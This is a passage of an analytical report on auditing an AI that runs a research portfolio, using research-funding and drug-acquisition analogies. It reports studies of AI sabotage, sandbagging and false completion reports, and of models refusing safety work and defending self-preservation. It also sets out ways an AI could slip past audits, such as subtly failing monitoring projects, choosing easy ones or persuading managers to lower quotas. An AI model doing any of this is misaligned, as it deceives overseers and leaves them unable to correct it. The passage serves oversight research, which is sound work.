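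The NIH wrote the priorities after awarding the grants, so the 29% were not necessarily mislabelled. Some may have fitted the earlier rules. An auditor of an AI portfolio should likewise judge each project by the agenda in force when the AI chose it.

The NIH also judged a project's relevance separately from its quality. A low-priority project could no longer receive AIDS money, but it could compete for other NIH funds. A portfolio auditor could similarly stop counting a software-testing project as monitoring research without cancelling it or accusing the AI of bad research.

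Projects that are only partly relevant are harder to count. Under the NIH's rules, a project that was less than 10% about AIDS did not count. Higher percentages were rounded up, so a project between 10% and 25% counted as 25%, one between 26% and 50% as 50%, and so on. If the developer adopted these rules, 480 projects that were each 10% monitoring would fill the quota of 120 while containing only 48 projects' worth of monitoring research. Using exact percentages would close this loophole, but someone would then have to decide whether a project was 10% monitoring or 12%.

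### Why stated priorities and actual work diverge

Economists study this kind of problem with principal–agent theory, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) introduced a set of papers applying the theory to research. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that in federally funded American research, the government is the principal and the scientific community is the agent.

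The government's lack of information causes both adverse selection, in which the principal knows too little to choose the best agent, and moral hazard, in which the principal can't see the work well enough to prevent shirking or other misbehaviour. A developer faces adverse selection when it decides which AI should run its research, and moral hazard when the AI reports that it has completed 120 monitoring projects.

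Researchers can exploit the second problem by giving old work a new label. The chemist Stuart Schreiber, in remarks that the Good Science Project reproduces, concluded that the only way to get funding was to propose studying something "that had already been done". A scientist who does this can confidently promise results, and may be able to spend the grant on a different idea. Schreiber complained that funders rarely backed his more unusual ideas, so the false label came as much from their caution as from the scientist's preferences. His testimony doesn't show how common the practice is. An AI could similarly meet a monitoring quota by resubmitting last quarter's experiments with small changes. The auditor can look for this by comparing the code and data of new projects with those of old ones.

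Braun (2003) describes a paradox in research funding, in which policymakers want the greatest public benefit without interfering with scientists' independence. He argues that contracts, and networks that bring other parties into the research, can reduce moral hazard by changing how burdensome scientists expect publicly directed work to be.

A developer has some advantages over a government that funds scientists. It can log everything its AI does, and it can give the AI the same choice a hundred times with different quotas, which no funder can do with a scientist. But the AI still knows more about the research than the developer does, and the logs are useful only if someone who can understand them has time to read them.

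### The cost of redirecting scientists

Scientists may be slow to follow a new agenda even if they don't object to it. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied NIH competitions that each offered roughly $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. To help separate the effect of the money from differences between applicants, he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and winners' papers were closer to the competition's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

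Myers also estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction, based on who entered each competition, how much it offered and how closely its topic matched their earlier work. Scientists would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, far more than the NIH's common grants provide. The American Economic Association's summary of the published research, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), explains that similarity to past work influenced the decision to apply much more than money did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had an effect about 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile.

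The cost of moving to a new research topic reflects years of specialised training, so a scientist's refusal to move is weak evidence of a conflicting goal. Paying for the move is not necessarily wasteful. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost.

An AI can change subject without years of retraining, so the difficulty of switching would be a weak explanation if its monitoring work shrank every time managers removed the quota. Habits from its training could still pull it back to familiar subjects, though, which would skew its work without any intent to steer the agenda.

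### Research funding and disease burden

Medical research is one of the few fields where researchers can compare a whole portfolio with a public goal. They usually measure the goal in disability-adjusted life-years, which combine the years people lose to early death with those they lose to illness or disability.

In 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared NIH funding for 29 diseases with several measures of the harm each disease caused. Life-years predicted funding best, explaining 39% of the variation according to *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011). Whether some diseases looked well funded depended on the measure, but AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received relatively generous funding whichever measure was used to predict it. An auditor could similarly measure each branch's allocation in projects, compute and staff time,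 and first investigate the branches that look wrong on all three.

The link with disease burden has not become stronger since. When Gillum and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2006, it explained 33%, according to *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, extended it to 46 diseases and found that burden explained 29% of the variation in 2019. Four of the diseases show how far funding and burden can diverge:

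| Disease | Share of US disease burden, 2019 | Share of NIH funding, 2019 | Change in share of burden since 2008 | Change in funding since 2008, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 0.4% | 7.7% | −40% | −19% |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 1.8% | 6.1% | +4% | +352% |
| Drug use disorders | 5.5% | 4.1% | +58% | +25% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4.5% | 0.3% | +4% | +16% |

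Funding in 2008 was a far better predictor, explaining 88% of the variation in 2019 funding by itself. Adding disease burden and health spending raised this only to 89%. Changes in burden were almost uncorrelated with changes in funding (a correlation of 0.08).

A mismatch between funding and disease burden can have legitimate reasons. The NIH also considers scientific opportunity and the balance of its portfolio, and a discovery about one disease may help with another. The 2026 paper *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* rejects the idea that funding should be proportional to burden. Ballreich and colleagues did not measure scientific opportunity, but they argue that it can't easily explain such stable funding, because the diseases most promising to study would have to be nearly the same 11 years later. They suspect that established staff, laboratories and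 advocacy groups are partly responsible. None of these factors involves a hidden goal, but together they can keep a portfolio away from its stated purpose for decades.

Other researchers reach different conclusions from similar data. Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found that disease burden explained less than 3% of the variation across 27 diseases. Sampat and Buterbaugh, in *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases*, found a strong relationship between funding and the deaths and hospital stays from a disease, and some evidence that funding for clinical trials responds more than other funding. An auditor would have the same freedom to choose a measure if an agenda specified only "useful research". Gracia's comparison of research funders had a similar weakness, because Gracia judged their choices by a kind of growth they weren't seeking.

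A gap can also close without any change in the research, and this can be mistaken for a success of research policy. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts*, matched 8.6 million papers from 1999–2021 with the worldwide burden of 16 groups of diseases. The mismatch fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because infectious diseases declined, while the distribution of research barely changed. When the researchers recalculated the trend with the 1999 distribution of research held constant, the mismatch fell just as much, but it didn't fall at all when they held disease burden constant instead.

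Portfolio auditors could use the same method. Suppose managers ask for 150 monitoring projects one year and 100 the next, and the AI runs 100 both years. The shortfall disappears only because the managers lowered the quota. If they lowered it because the AI kept missing it, the AI has in effect changed the agenda.

### Sponsors that choose the question

Industry-funded research is a closer parallel to agenda steering, because the sponsor often has an obvious motive and the individual studies can be sound. Lisa Bero, a research-integrity specialist at the University of Colorado, reviewed the evidence at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). In drug research, the choice of questions often differs by sponsor, while the quality of methods such as randomisation usually doesn't.

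Bero and her colleagues searched for every study of sponsors' influence on research agendas. They found 36, of which 19 compared the topics that different sponsors funded, seven analysed internal company documents, and ten used surveys or interviews. Sponsors' agendas rarely matched the questions most important to public health. Coca-Cola, for instance, was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry concerned physical inactivity and 10% concerned highly processed food.

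Five tobacco companies went further through their Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects studied subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air, and none examined secondhand smoke. The center funded other projects on secondhand smoke, but these bypassed peer review and the companies used them in court. Bero calls the harmless-looking peer-reviewed work "distracting research". Repeating the carpet experiments would have revealed nothing wrong, and the same is true of repeating the honest projects in a steered portfolio.

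Topic counts cannot prove a motive. A drinks company might fund exercise research because exercise scientists apply to it, and Bero accepted that sponsors can fund whatever they want. The internal documents were much stronger evidence because they described the companies' strategies, but most became public only through lawsuits. An AI's logs could be similarly useful if the AI records its reasons, which it may not do.

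Asking the researchers is less reliable. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* notes disagreement over whether industry ties skew academic agendas, and says that people may overlook outside influences on their own choices. Formal declarations can also be wrong. Bero and her colleagues interviewed the lead academics on industry-funded drug trials whose papers stated that the sponsor had no role in designing or conducting the study, and 92% of them said that the sponsor had been involved in the design. An auditor should therefore check an AI's written reasons against its logs and experimental results.

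### The case for human direction

People who review only finished work don't see the directions the AI passed over. Open-ended research also has no fixed endpoint to check against, and one early mistake can spoil every later project that depends on it. Managers who approve directions as the work proceeds can catch such a mistake sooner.

Setting an agenda also takes fairly little human attention. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 projects would take 167 hours a quarter, and doing the same for 100,000 projects would take about 35 people working full-time. Ten quotas and a few written reasons take much less time to review, and their number doesn't grow with the portfolio.

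Some AI developers also expect people to keep this role. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics there, imagines a future in which machines make the discoveries, while mathematicians try to understand those discoveries and decide which questions to pursue next. Choosing what matters depends partly on values, so being better at research would not by itself entitle an AI to decide.

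### Discoveries that nobody planned

A fixed agenda can exclude discoveries that its writers did not foresee. Google DeepMind gives the example of Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the AI's blocked the scarring. This is one success that the developer selected, but it shows how a list of approved drugs might have excluded the two that blocked scarring.

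Peltz had still chosen the disease. An agenda can be strict about branches and leave the AI free within them, and the free share allows for surprises that fit no quota. Human funders do something similar with flexible grants. *Why researchers change direction*, from the Research on Research Institute, says these grants may let researchers follow promising new directions. A larger free share for an AI allows more unexpected discoveries but also more steering, and nobody has measured the best size.

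Managers can also change the agenda when circumstances change. Among the papers that Schmallenbach and colleagues studied, the share on the category of disease that includes COVID-19 rose from 3% in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years. People can evidently redirect research quickly when the need is obvious. This is harder when only the AI understands a promising result, and managers have to rely on the AI's reasons and predictions.

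### When people write the agenda on AI advice

The agenda is a poor check if the AI helped to write it. An AI could deliberately delay monitoring by persuading managers to lower the quota, then following their instructions exactly. Ordinary bias could have a similar effect, since the 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested tended to recommend AI itself when people asked what to study or invest in.

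One reply is to have managers draft the agenda before they consult the AI. They seal the draft, ask for advice, and record each change and the reason for it. If the draft has 150 monitoring projects and the final agenda has 120, the auditor can compare the AI's choices with both figures and test the claims that led to the cut. The managers may have been right to change their minds, so the cut is only a reason to look more closely.

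The people who write the draft also need enough knowledge to disagree with the AI. Google DeepMind suggests that young scientists may need periods of training without AI agents to develop their own judgement. The same practice could help an organisation keep some staff who can write an agenda unaided.

AI can influence the draft even if nobody asks it for advice. Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, argue that AI research assistants improve disproportionately in the areas that public benchmarks cover. If few benchmarks test monitoring research, the AI may become relatively bad at it, and managers who want quick results may give it less of that work. Spelda and Stritecky recommend diversifying benchmarks by adding ones whose scores are hard to predict from existing tests.

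The managers will also have read last quarter's results, which the AI produced. If the AI ran weak pilot studies on monitoring, the managers could still set the quota too low, even in an honest draft written without its help. People would have to run some of the pilots themselves, or at least choose which ones to repeat, to get evidence that doesn't come from the system they are auditing.

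## Project histories and branches that repeatedly stall

An AI can start all 120 monitoring projects that its managers asked for and still delay monitoring technology by abandoning most of them or making them fail. Quotas and forecasts cover what the AI starts, so the auditor has to follow every project to its end to find a stall.

### Logging every start and every ending

Before work begins, each project needs a record of its branch, question, budget and the result that would count as a success. If the AI could define success afterwards, it could call the same small improvement a failure in a monitoring project and a success in a chip project. When the project ends, the auditor adds the outcome (success, failure, abandonment, no clear result or refusal), the compute used, who decided to stop, and the stated reason.

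The organisation's software should create these records automatically, because an AI that kept its own log could leave out a pilot study it dropped after an hour. The auditor can also check the log against the compute bills to find unrecorded work.

The auditor then calculates each branch's failure rate, counting every project that ended without a success, and compares it with the rate in branches of similar difficulty. Judging difficulty is the weak part of the method. The auditor can estimate it from how often people failed at the same kind of work before the AI took over, though those people may have picked easier projects.

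Stated reasons can also mislead. *DiscoVerse* (2025) describes an AI system that searches the drug company Roche's old development files. Companies typically give one or two official reasons for dropping a drug, such as safety or poor efficacy, when several causes had combined. A log that allows only one reason per project would lose the same information. The auditor can still check whether the AI applies a reason evenly, for example whether "unpromising early results" ends monitoring projects sooner than chip projects.

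The metrics proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), could supply some of these records. The paper argues that existing data are mainly capability test scores, which may not reflect how companies use AI in research. Its proposed metrics include capital's share of AI R&D spending, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. It recommends that companies and outside organisations start tracking these metrics, with government support.

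One of the questions behind the proposal is whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety, which is close to what a portfolio auditor wants to know. But company-wide totals would not reveal a stall in one branch. The auditor would need the spending and staff time for each branch and the outcome of each project. Confirmed subversion incidents could also help auditors estimate how much sabotage raises a branch's failure rate, a figure they have to assume for now.

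### Why dropped projects deserve an audit

Colleagues tend to discover a false success when they try to build on it, but a false failure usually ends the work, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. In the talk *Low-stakes Control*, Hebbar (2025) argues that an AI could probably hide a good technique more easily than promote a bad one, since people closely examine whatever they choose to pursue.

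Suppose the AI runs 100 short pilot studies and recommends ten for expansion, and the staff have 50 hours for review. They would sensibly spend five hours on each of the ten. If the AI had planted a bug in one of the other 90, they would miss it.

### How much a run of failures proves

Most research fails, so honest branches often stall. If honest projects fail 70% of the time and each branch runs three projects, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. Among 40 honest branches, about 14 would have only failures.

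Runs of this kind are even more common in longer histories. An honest branch with ten projects has an 86% chance of at least three consecutive failures somewhere in its record, so an auditor who searched for such runs would find them in most honest branches of this length.

A likelihood ratio makes better use of the record. It measures how many times more probable the whole sequence of results would be if the AI were steering than if it were honest. Suppose steering raises the failure rate from 70% to 90%:

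1. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.29.
2. Each success multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33.
3. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A failure adds 0.251 and a success subtracts 1.099.
4. In a steered branch, the average project therefore adds 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099, or 0.116.
5. The logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so a ratio of 100 takes about 4.605 / 0.116, or 40 projects on average.

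Three failures in a row are only 2.1 times more probable under steering than under honesty. After 40 projects, a typical steered branch would have 36 failures and four successes, which is about 105 times more probable under steering. A typical honest branch would have 28 failures and 12 successes, which is about 470 times more probable under honesty.

At 120 monitoring projects a quarter, the auditor would have 40 results within about a month. A branch with five projects a quarter would take two years. The wait also depends heavily on how much damage the AI does:

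| Failure rate under steering, if the honest rate is 70% | Average number of projects needed for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 750 |
| 80% | 180 |
| 90% | 40 |
| 100% | 13 |

An AI that spoiled only a few projects could therefore go undetected for years. It could also raise its success rate by choosing easy monitoring projects that contribute little, so the auditor has to assess how useful the successful projects were.

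If the 70% figure is right, an auditor who updates the ratio after every project and raises an alarm when it reaches 100 will wrongly flag at most 1% of honest branches, although false alarms add up across many branches. This limit is no longer guaranteed if the figure is wrong. In any branch where honest projects fail more than about 81% of the time, the ratio drifts upwards and the auditor will eventually flag an innocent AI. With an honest failure rate of 85%, that takes about 94 projects on average.

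The auditor could easily make such a mistake. If the 70% came from only 40 projects in comparison branches, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 84%. Projects that share code also aren't independent evidence, because one bug can ruin ten of them.

### Drug companies that bought rival projects and dropped them

Economists have used project histories to look for deliberate shelving in the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tested whether established companies sometimes buy a young competitor to stop its research. Their example is Questcor, which had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a competing synthetic drug but did not develop it.

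Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies had started between 1989 and 2010. They counted two drugs as overlapping if both treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism. This gave them three groups to compare:

| Project's history | Share of projects | Estimated chance of development activity in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody bought the company | 78% | 19.9% |
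| A company with no overlapping drug bought it | 17% | 17.5% |
| A company with an overlapping drug bought it | 5% | 13.4% |

The last two groups differ by 4.1 percentage points, or 23% of the rate in the second group. Their development rates were statistically indistinguishable in the years before the purchase, which suggests that the overlapping projects were not already in trouble.

The pattern also fitted the motive, since the drop occurred mainly where the buyer faced few competing products and where the patent on its own drug had more than five years left. Purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the US antitrust authorities. Companies discontinued 94.6% of the projects from deals just below that threshold and 83.3% of those from deals just above it. The difference was not significant around an arbitrary threshold with no legal meaning.

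Cunningham and colleagues then tested several innocent explanations:

| Innocent explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer kept only the best of several projects | Look only at companies that had a single drug | The gap was larger |
| The buyer was slow to develop the drug | Leave out projects with no activity at all after the purchase | The gap disappeared, which points to immediate termination |
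| The buyer wanted the technology | Compare the buyer's later drugs with the dropped one | They were no more similar than its earlier drugs |
| The buyer wanted the staff | Follow the inventors | Only 22% moved to the buyer, and they then filed about 30% fewer patents |
| The buyer wanted cheap leftovers from a failing company | Compare the prices | Overlapping companies were not significantly cheaper |

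To estimate how common the practice was, they assumed that buyers never developed the drugs they had bought to kill, and developed the other overlapping projects as often as any other purchase. Killer acquisitions would then make up 23% of the overlapping deals (1 − 13.4/17.5). Since 22.7% of the purchased projects overlapped, that is 5.3% of all acquisitions. Replacing 17.5% with 19.9% as the comparison rate raises the estimate to 7.4%.

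On these figures, at least two-thirds of the overlapping purchases were innocent. The statistics are evidence about the group and do not show which companies acted deliberately. Similarly, an auditor who found a high failure rate among monitoring projects would not know which ones the AI had spoiled.

The drug records were also incomplete. Companies had reported ending only 14% of the projects, although earlier research implies that more than 80% of drugs fail. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had to treat a lack of activity as a sign that a project had ended. A developer that logged the end of every project would have better data.

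### Later challenges to the drug study

Barnett (2023), in *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined*, offers several other explanations. A company might buy an overlapping project as a backup in case its own drug failed, then drop whichever did worse. Two drugs with the same mechanism might suit different patients, so they might not compete. The buyer might also have used the dropped project's clinical data or know-how, which a comparison of chemical structures would miss. Most of the dropped drugs would probably have failed anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that without killer acquisitions about 13 more projects a year would continue, but Barnett cites a calculation that at most one of them would reach the market.

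*"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a commentary by the consultancy Economists Incorporated, raises another possibility, that a company already making a similar drug may recognise sooner that the new one won't work. This objection is especially relevant to AI, because a system that is unusually good at research on monitoring might abandon weak monitoring projects early, and its record would look like a stall. If the AI is quick to recognise failure, the branch's few successes should be better or cheaper than those elsewhere, which the auditor could check.

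None of these explanations easily accounts for the higher rate of discontinuation just below the antitrust threshold. Still, some later research is more favourable to acquisitions. Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025), in *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, found that buyers of diabetes drugs dropped most projects while they were still far from the market. Some early purchases led to more patents when the two companies' technologies were also similar. Al-Chanati (2025), in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, reports that small companies' drugs were more likely to launch after a purchase by a large company than by another small one. That comparison is between buyers of different sizes, so it doesn't rule out deliberate shelving when the drugs overlap.

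Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues tried to identify individual cases in *Ex-post evaluation* (2024), a study for the European Commission. They found 240 deals from 2014–2018 that involved closely overlapping drug projects. In 183 of them, a company later discontinued at least one of the overlapping drugs. Excluding cases with an apparent technical or clinical reason left 92. They checked many of these by hand against company reports, trade press and trial records, and could dismiss only three, whose drugs were still in development.

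That left 89 of the 240 deals, or 37%, that deserved further scrutiny. For most of the cases Buccirossi and colleagues examined, the public evidence could neither establish a killer acquisition nor rule one out. A statistical model trained to pick out suspicious deals didn't help, because the evidence on the deals it selected was just as inconclusive. They concluded that investigators would need the companies' internal documents.

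An auditor could adapt the drug study by treating the day an AI takes over a branch as the purchase date. Suppose 32% of monitoring projects succeeded under human researchers and 15% succeed under the AI, while the success rate in comparable branches rises from 30% to 33%. Monitoring's rate fell 17 points while the others' rose three, so it dropped 20 points relative to them. This comparison removes the effect of any difficulty that predates the handover and affects people and the AI equally. It can't distinguish sabotage from an AI that is worse than people at research on monitoring.

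### Innocent reasons for a stall in AI research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one reason why safety work might stall under a harmless AI. It places research tasks on a scale from "crisp" to "fuzzy". A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as whether a proof is valid. A fuzzy task has none, and experts may disagree about the answer. The hardest fuzzy tasks to supervise are those on which human judgement is also consistently flawed.

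Research on AI capabilities has more tasks with clear measures of success than safety research does. Developers train a model, measure its score, change the training and try again. Safety researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it causes harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Progress is therefore likely to be faster, or at least easier to demonstrate, where results are easier to measure.

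This difference alone could produce a suspicious record. Suppose 30% of projects really succeed in both chips and monitoring, but reviewers recognise 95% of the successes in chips and only 60% of those in monitoring. The recorded failure rates would be 71.5% for chips and 82% for monitoring, which is just above the 81% at which the likelihood ratio starts to drift towards an accusation. A harmless AI that followed the recorded results would also move effort from monitoring to chips.

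An auditor should therefore compare monitoring with other branches whose results are hard to grade. Few branches may qualify, and it is hard to judge whether the AI was right to drop one. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, including deciding which directions are worth pursuing, among the important tasks that people supervise badly.

A stall can also go unnoticed when the work is hard to grade. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by AI developers in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. If an AI cheats on a monitoring project or falsely reports finishing it, the log may list a failed project as a success. Training on human feedback may make this worse, because it teaches models to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers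 miss.

A model's work habits can also cause a branch to stall. Epoch AI found that recent models tend to rely on their first attempts, and a model that does this will give up too early in branches where the first attempt rarely works.

### Refusals of safety research

Some projects stall because the AI declines to do them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, while another AI played the user and supplied the results of the model's actions. Each task involved changing or monitoring an AI system and gave the model opportunities to do poor work on purpose.

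The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage. An AI grader flagged some of the records, but all those in the sample that people checked were false alarms. In most of them, the model had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. An auditor who uses an AI to read the histories of dropped projects should expect similar false alarms.

Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, Opus 4.1 much less often, and GPT-5 very rarely or never. Refusals depended most on the purpose of the research. The two models that often refused did so far more when the aim was, for example, to reduce an AI's self-preservation or mistaken whistle-blowing than when it was to improve mathematics or fix software errors. Telling the model that it would be the system under study made no overall difference.

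The models sometimes objected to the aim, for instance by arguing that self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping. They also objected to helping train themselves, or said that changes to a company's live models needed human approval, in which case they sometimes offered recommendations instead.

A model that refuses a task until a human approves it may be doing what its developer trained it to do. A refusal that defends self-preservation is closer to a conflicting goal, although the model states this reason openly and may have picked it up from training by accident. The branch loses projects in either case, but if the log records each refusal and its reason, managers can give the task to another model or to a person.

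Refusals do not always appear as refusals in the log. Souly and colleagues had the models work alone and gave them a tool for reporting that a task was complete. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often used the tool without attempting the task, though they sometimes started work after two or three automatic reminders. An auditor who relied on these reports would have counted many untouched projects as finished.

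The researchers also ran into refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text that described the test scenarios. In another project, it refused to edit records to make models say they were in real use when they were being tested. It agreed after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, but the early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation. An organisation might therefore revive some stalled branches by explaining the research better.

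The absence of sabotage is weaker evidence than the refusals. A model that sabotages research only when it is confident nobody will notice could have passed, and models may have recognised the test. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

### Re-running dropped projects at random

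The auditor can have people or a different AI run a random sample of the projects that the first AI dropped, as with the ideas it rejected at the outset. The sample has to be random because the first AI, if asked to suggest projects, would have an incentive to pick the hopeless ones. The new team gets the original question and budget but not the first AI's code or conclusion.

Suppose the team re-runs 20 of the dropped projects and all of them fail. If a share s of the dropped projects would have succeeded, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − s)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives s = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the dropped projects would have succeeded with the new team.

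| Re-runs, all of which fail | 95% upper bound on the share that would have succeeded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A bound of 14% may not be very reassuring. If the AI ran 100 projects and dropped 90, up to 12 or 13 of the dropped projects could have worked, which is more than the ten that did.

Re-runs are nevertheless good at detecting severe sabotage. In the earlier example, steering raised the failure rate from 70% to 90%, so 20 of every 90 failures (22%) should have been successes. The chance that re-running 20 randomly chosen failures would reveal none of these lost successes is below 1%, assuming the new team succeeds whenever an honest first attempt would have. If the team finds only half of them, perhaps because its errors are correlated with the first AI's, that chance rises to almost 10%.

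A re-run may succeed because the second team was luckier or had better tools, so one success doesn't prove sabotage. If 5% of honestly dropped projects would succeed on a second attempt, 20 re-runs of such projects would include at least one success 64% of the time. The auditor should therefore also re-run projects from branches the AI has no reason to delay, and compare the success rates. Twenty re-runs in monitoring and 20 elsewhere would add about 4% to the cost of a 1,000-project portfolio, if the projects are of similar size.

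A successful re-run also lets the auditor compare its code and data with those of the failed run to find out what went wrong. A single bug could be an honest mistake. But if the same kind of bug keeps appearing in monitoring projects, and the AI avoids it in equally complex chip projects, difficulty and bad luck become much less convincing explanations.

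## Blinded audits, base rates and false alarms

No well-known study has measured the false-positive rate of a portfolio audit. The nearest evidence comes from blinded audits, in which people judge AI models or pieces of research without knowing which ones somebody has corrupted. There is a longer record in medicine, where British statisticians have spent more than 20 years looking for dangerous doctors and failing hospitals among thousands of ordinary ones.

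### An audit of five models

Anthropic has tested whether its pre-release checks would catch a model working against the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. They added two benign models, and an automated agent put all five through simulated tasks written from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

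Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly only once in 32 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the error rates are still very uncertain. An audit that wrongly flagged 78% of innocent models would clear two in a row about 5% of the time, and one that caught only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about as often. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5%, Anthropic would have to audit 59 innocent models with no false flags.

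Other blinded tests don't provide a reliable false-alarm rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models for auditors to practise on, but every one has an implanted hidden behaviour, so the test measures detection and not false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that their auditors wrongly flagged all three benign models in one phase and two of the three in the next, but they consider this sample too small to estimate error rates.

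How Anthropic's audit succeeded is also discouraging for a method that relies on totals. The automated agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts of the other two contained overt sabotage and statements of intent, but averaging hid these among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. The human auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The choice of baseline also mattered, because both benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Claude. An auditor who used the released model as the baseline would have seen raised scores in all five models.

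Treutlein and colleagues expect subtler sabotage to be much harder to catch. If each bad action looks like an honest mistake, they write, auditors might have to examine patterns such as average performance across tasks. The researchers had not seen their automated agents do this effectively. A portfolio audit would have to examine patterns in choices as well as performance.

### Misbehaviour without a hidden goal

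A model can appear to be steering toward its own agenda when its behavior has another cause. *Gram*, a Google DeepMind study (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), placed Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to sabotage something. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, in many cases because they played a role too enthusiastically or pursued their assigned goal too hard, which the researchers call "overeagerness". The rate usually fell close to zero when the researchers made the simulations more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave.

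The team's own account, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, describes a model that had to summarise a budget spreadsheet recommending its replacement. It acted to preserve itself in 6.2% of runs, but the rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers removed one sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A portfolio auditor could likewise delete a sentence from the AI's instructions and ask it to allocate the projects again. If monitoring's share recovers, the organisation's own wording may have caused the cut.

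At a rate of 2.5% per run, the chance of at least one incident in 100 runs is 92%. An auditor who treated a single incident as proof of a hidden goal would therefore accuse nearly every model like these. In a reply under the article, the team argues that a model this sensitive to particular phrases is effectively misaligned anyway. That may be right, but in the same reply the team also distinguishes persistent drives from sporadic, uncoordinated misbehaviour. Agenda steering requires a persistent drive, because scattered lapses would not keep shifting the allocation in the same direction for months.

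### How many accusations would be correct

The most relevant error rates come from an audit of individual AI safety experiments. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors separated sabotaged from honest work with an AUROC of only 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77). At one threshold, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged work and 31% of the honest work. They were instructed not to count the choice of research question as sabotage, so these rates do not cover agenda steering.

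They can still illustrate what happens when steering is rare. The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate as well as on the audit:

share of flags that are correct = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

If 1% of 10,000 cases involve steering, 100 are steered and 9,900 are innocent. An audit that flags 51% of the steered cases and 31% of the innocent ones produces 51 correct flags and 3,069 false ones, so only 1.6% of its flags are correct. An audit with a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5% produces 50 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 9% are correct. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% while still detecting 50% of steered cases reduces the false flags to 99 and raises the correct share to about 34%.

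| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags at a base rate of 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% |
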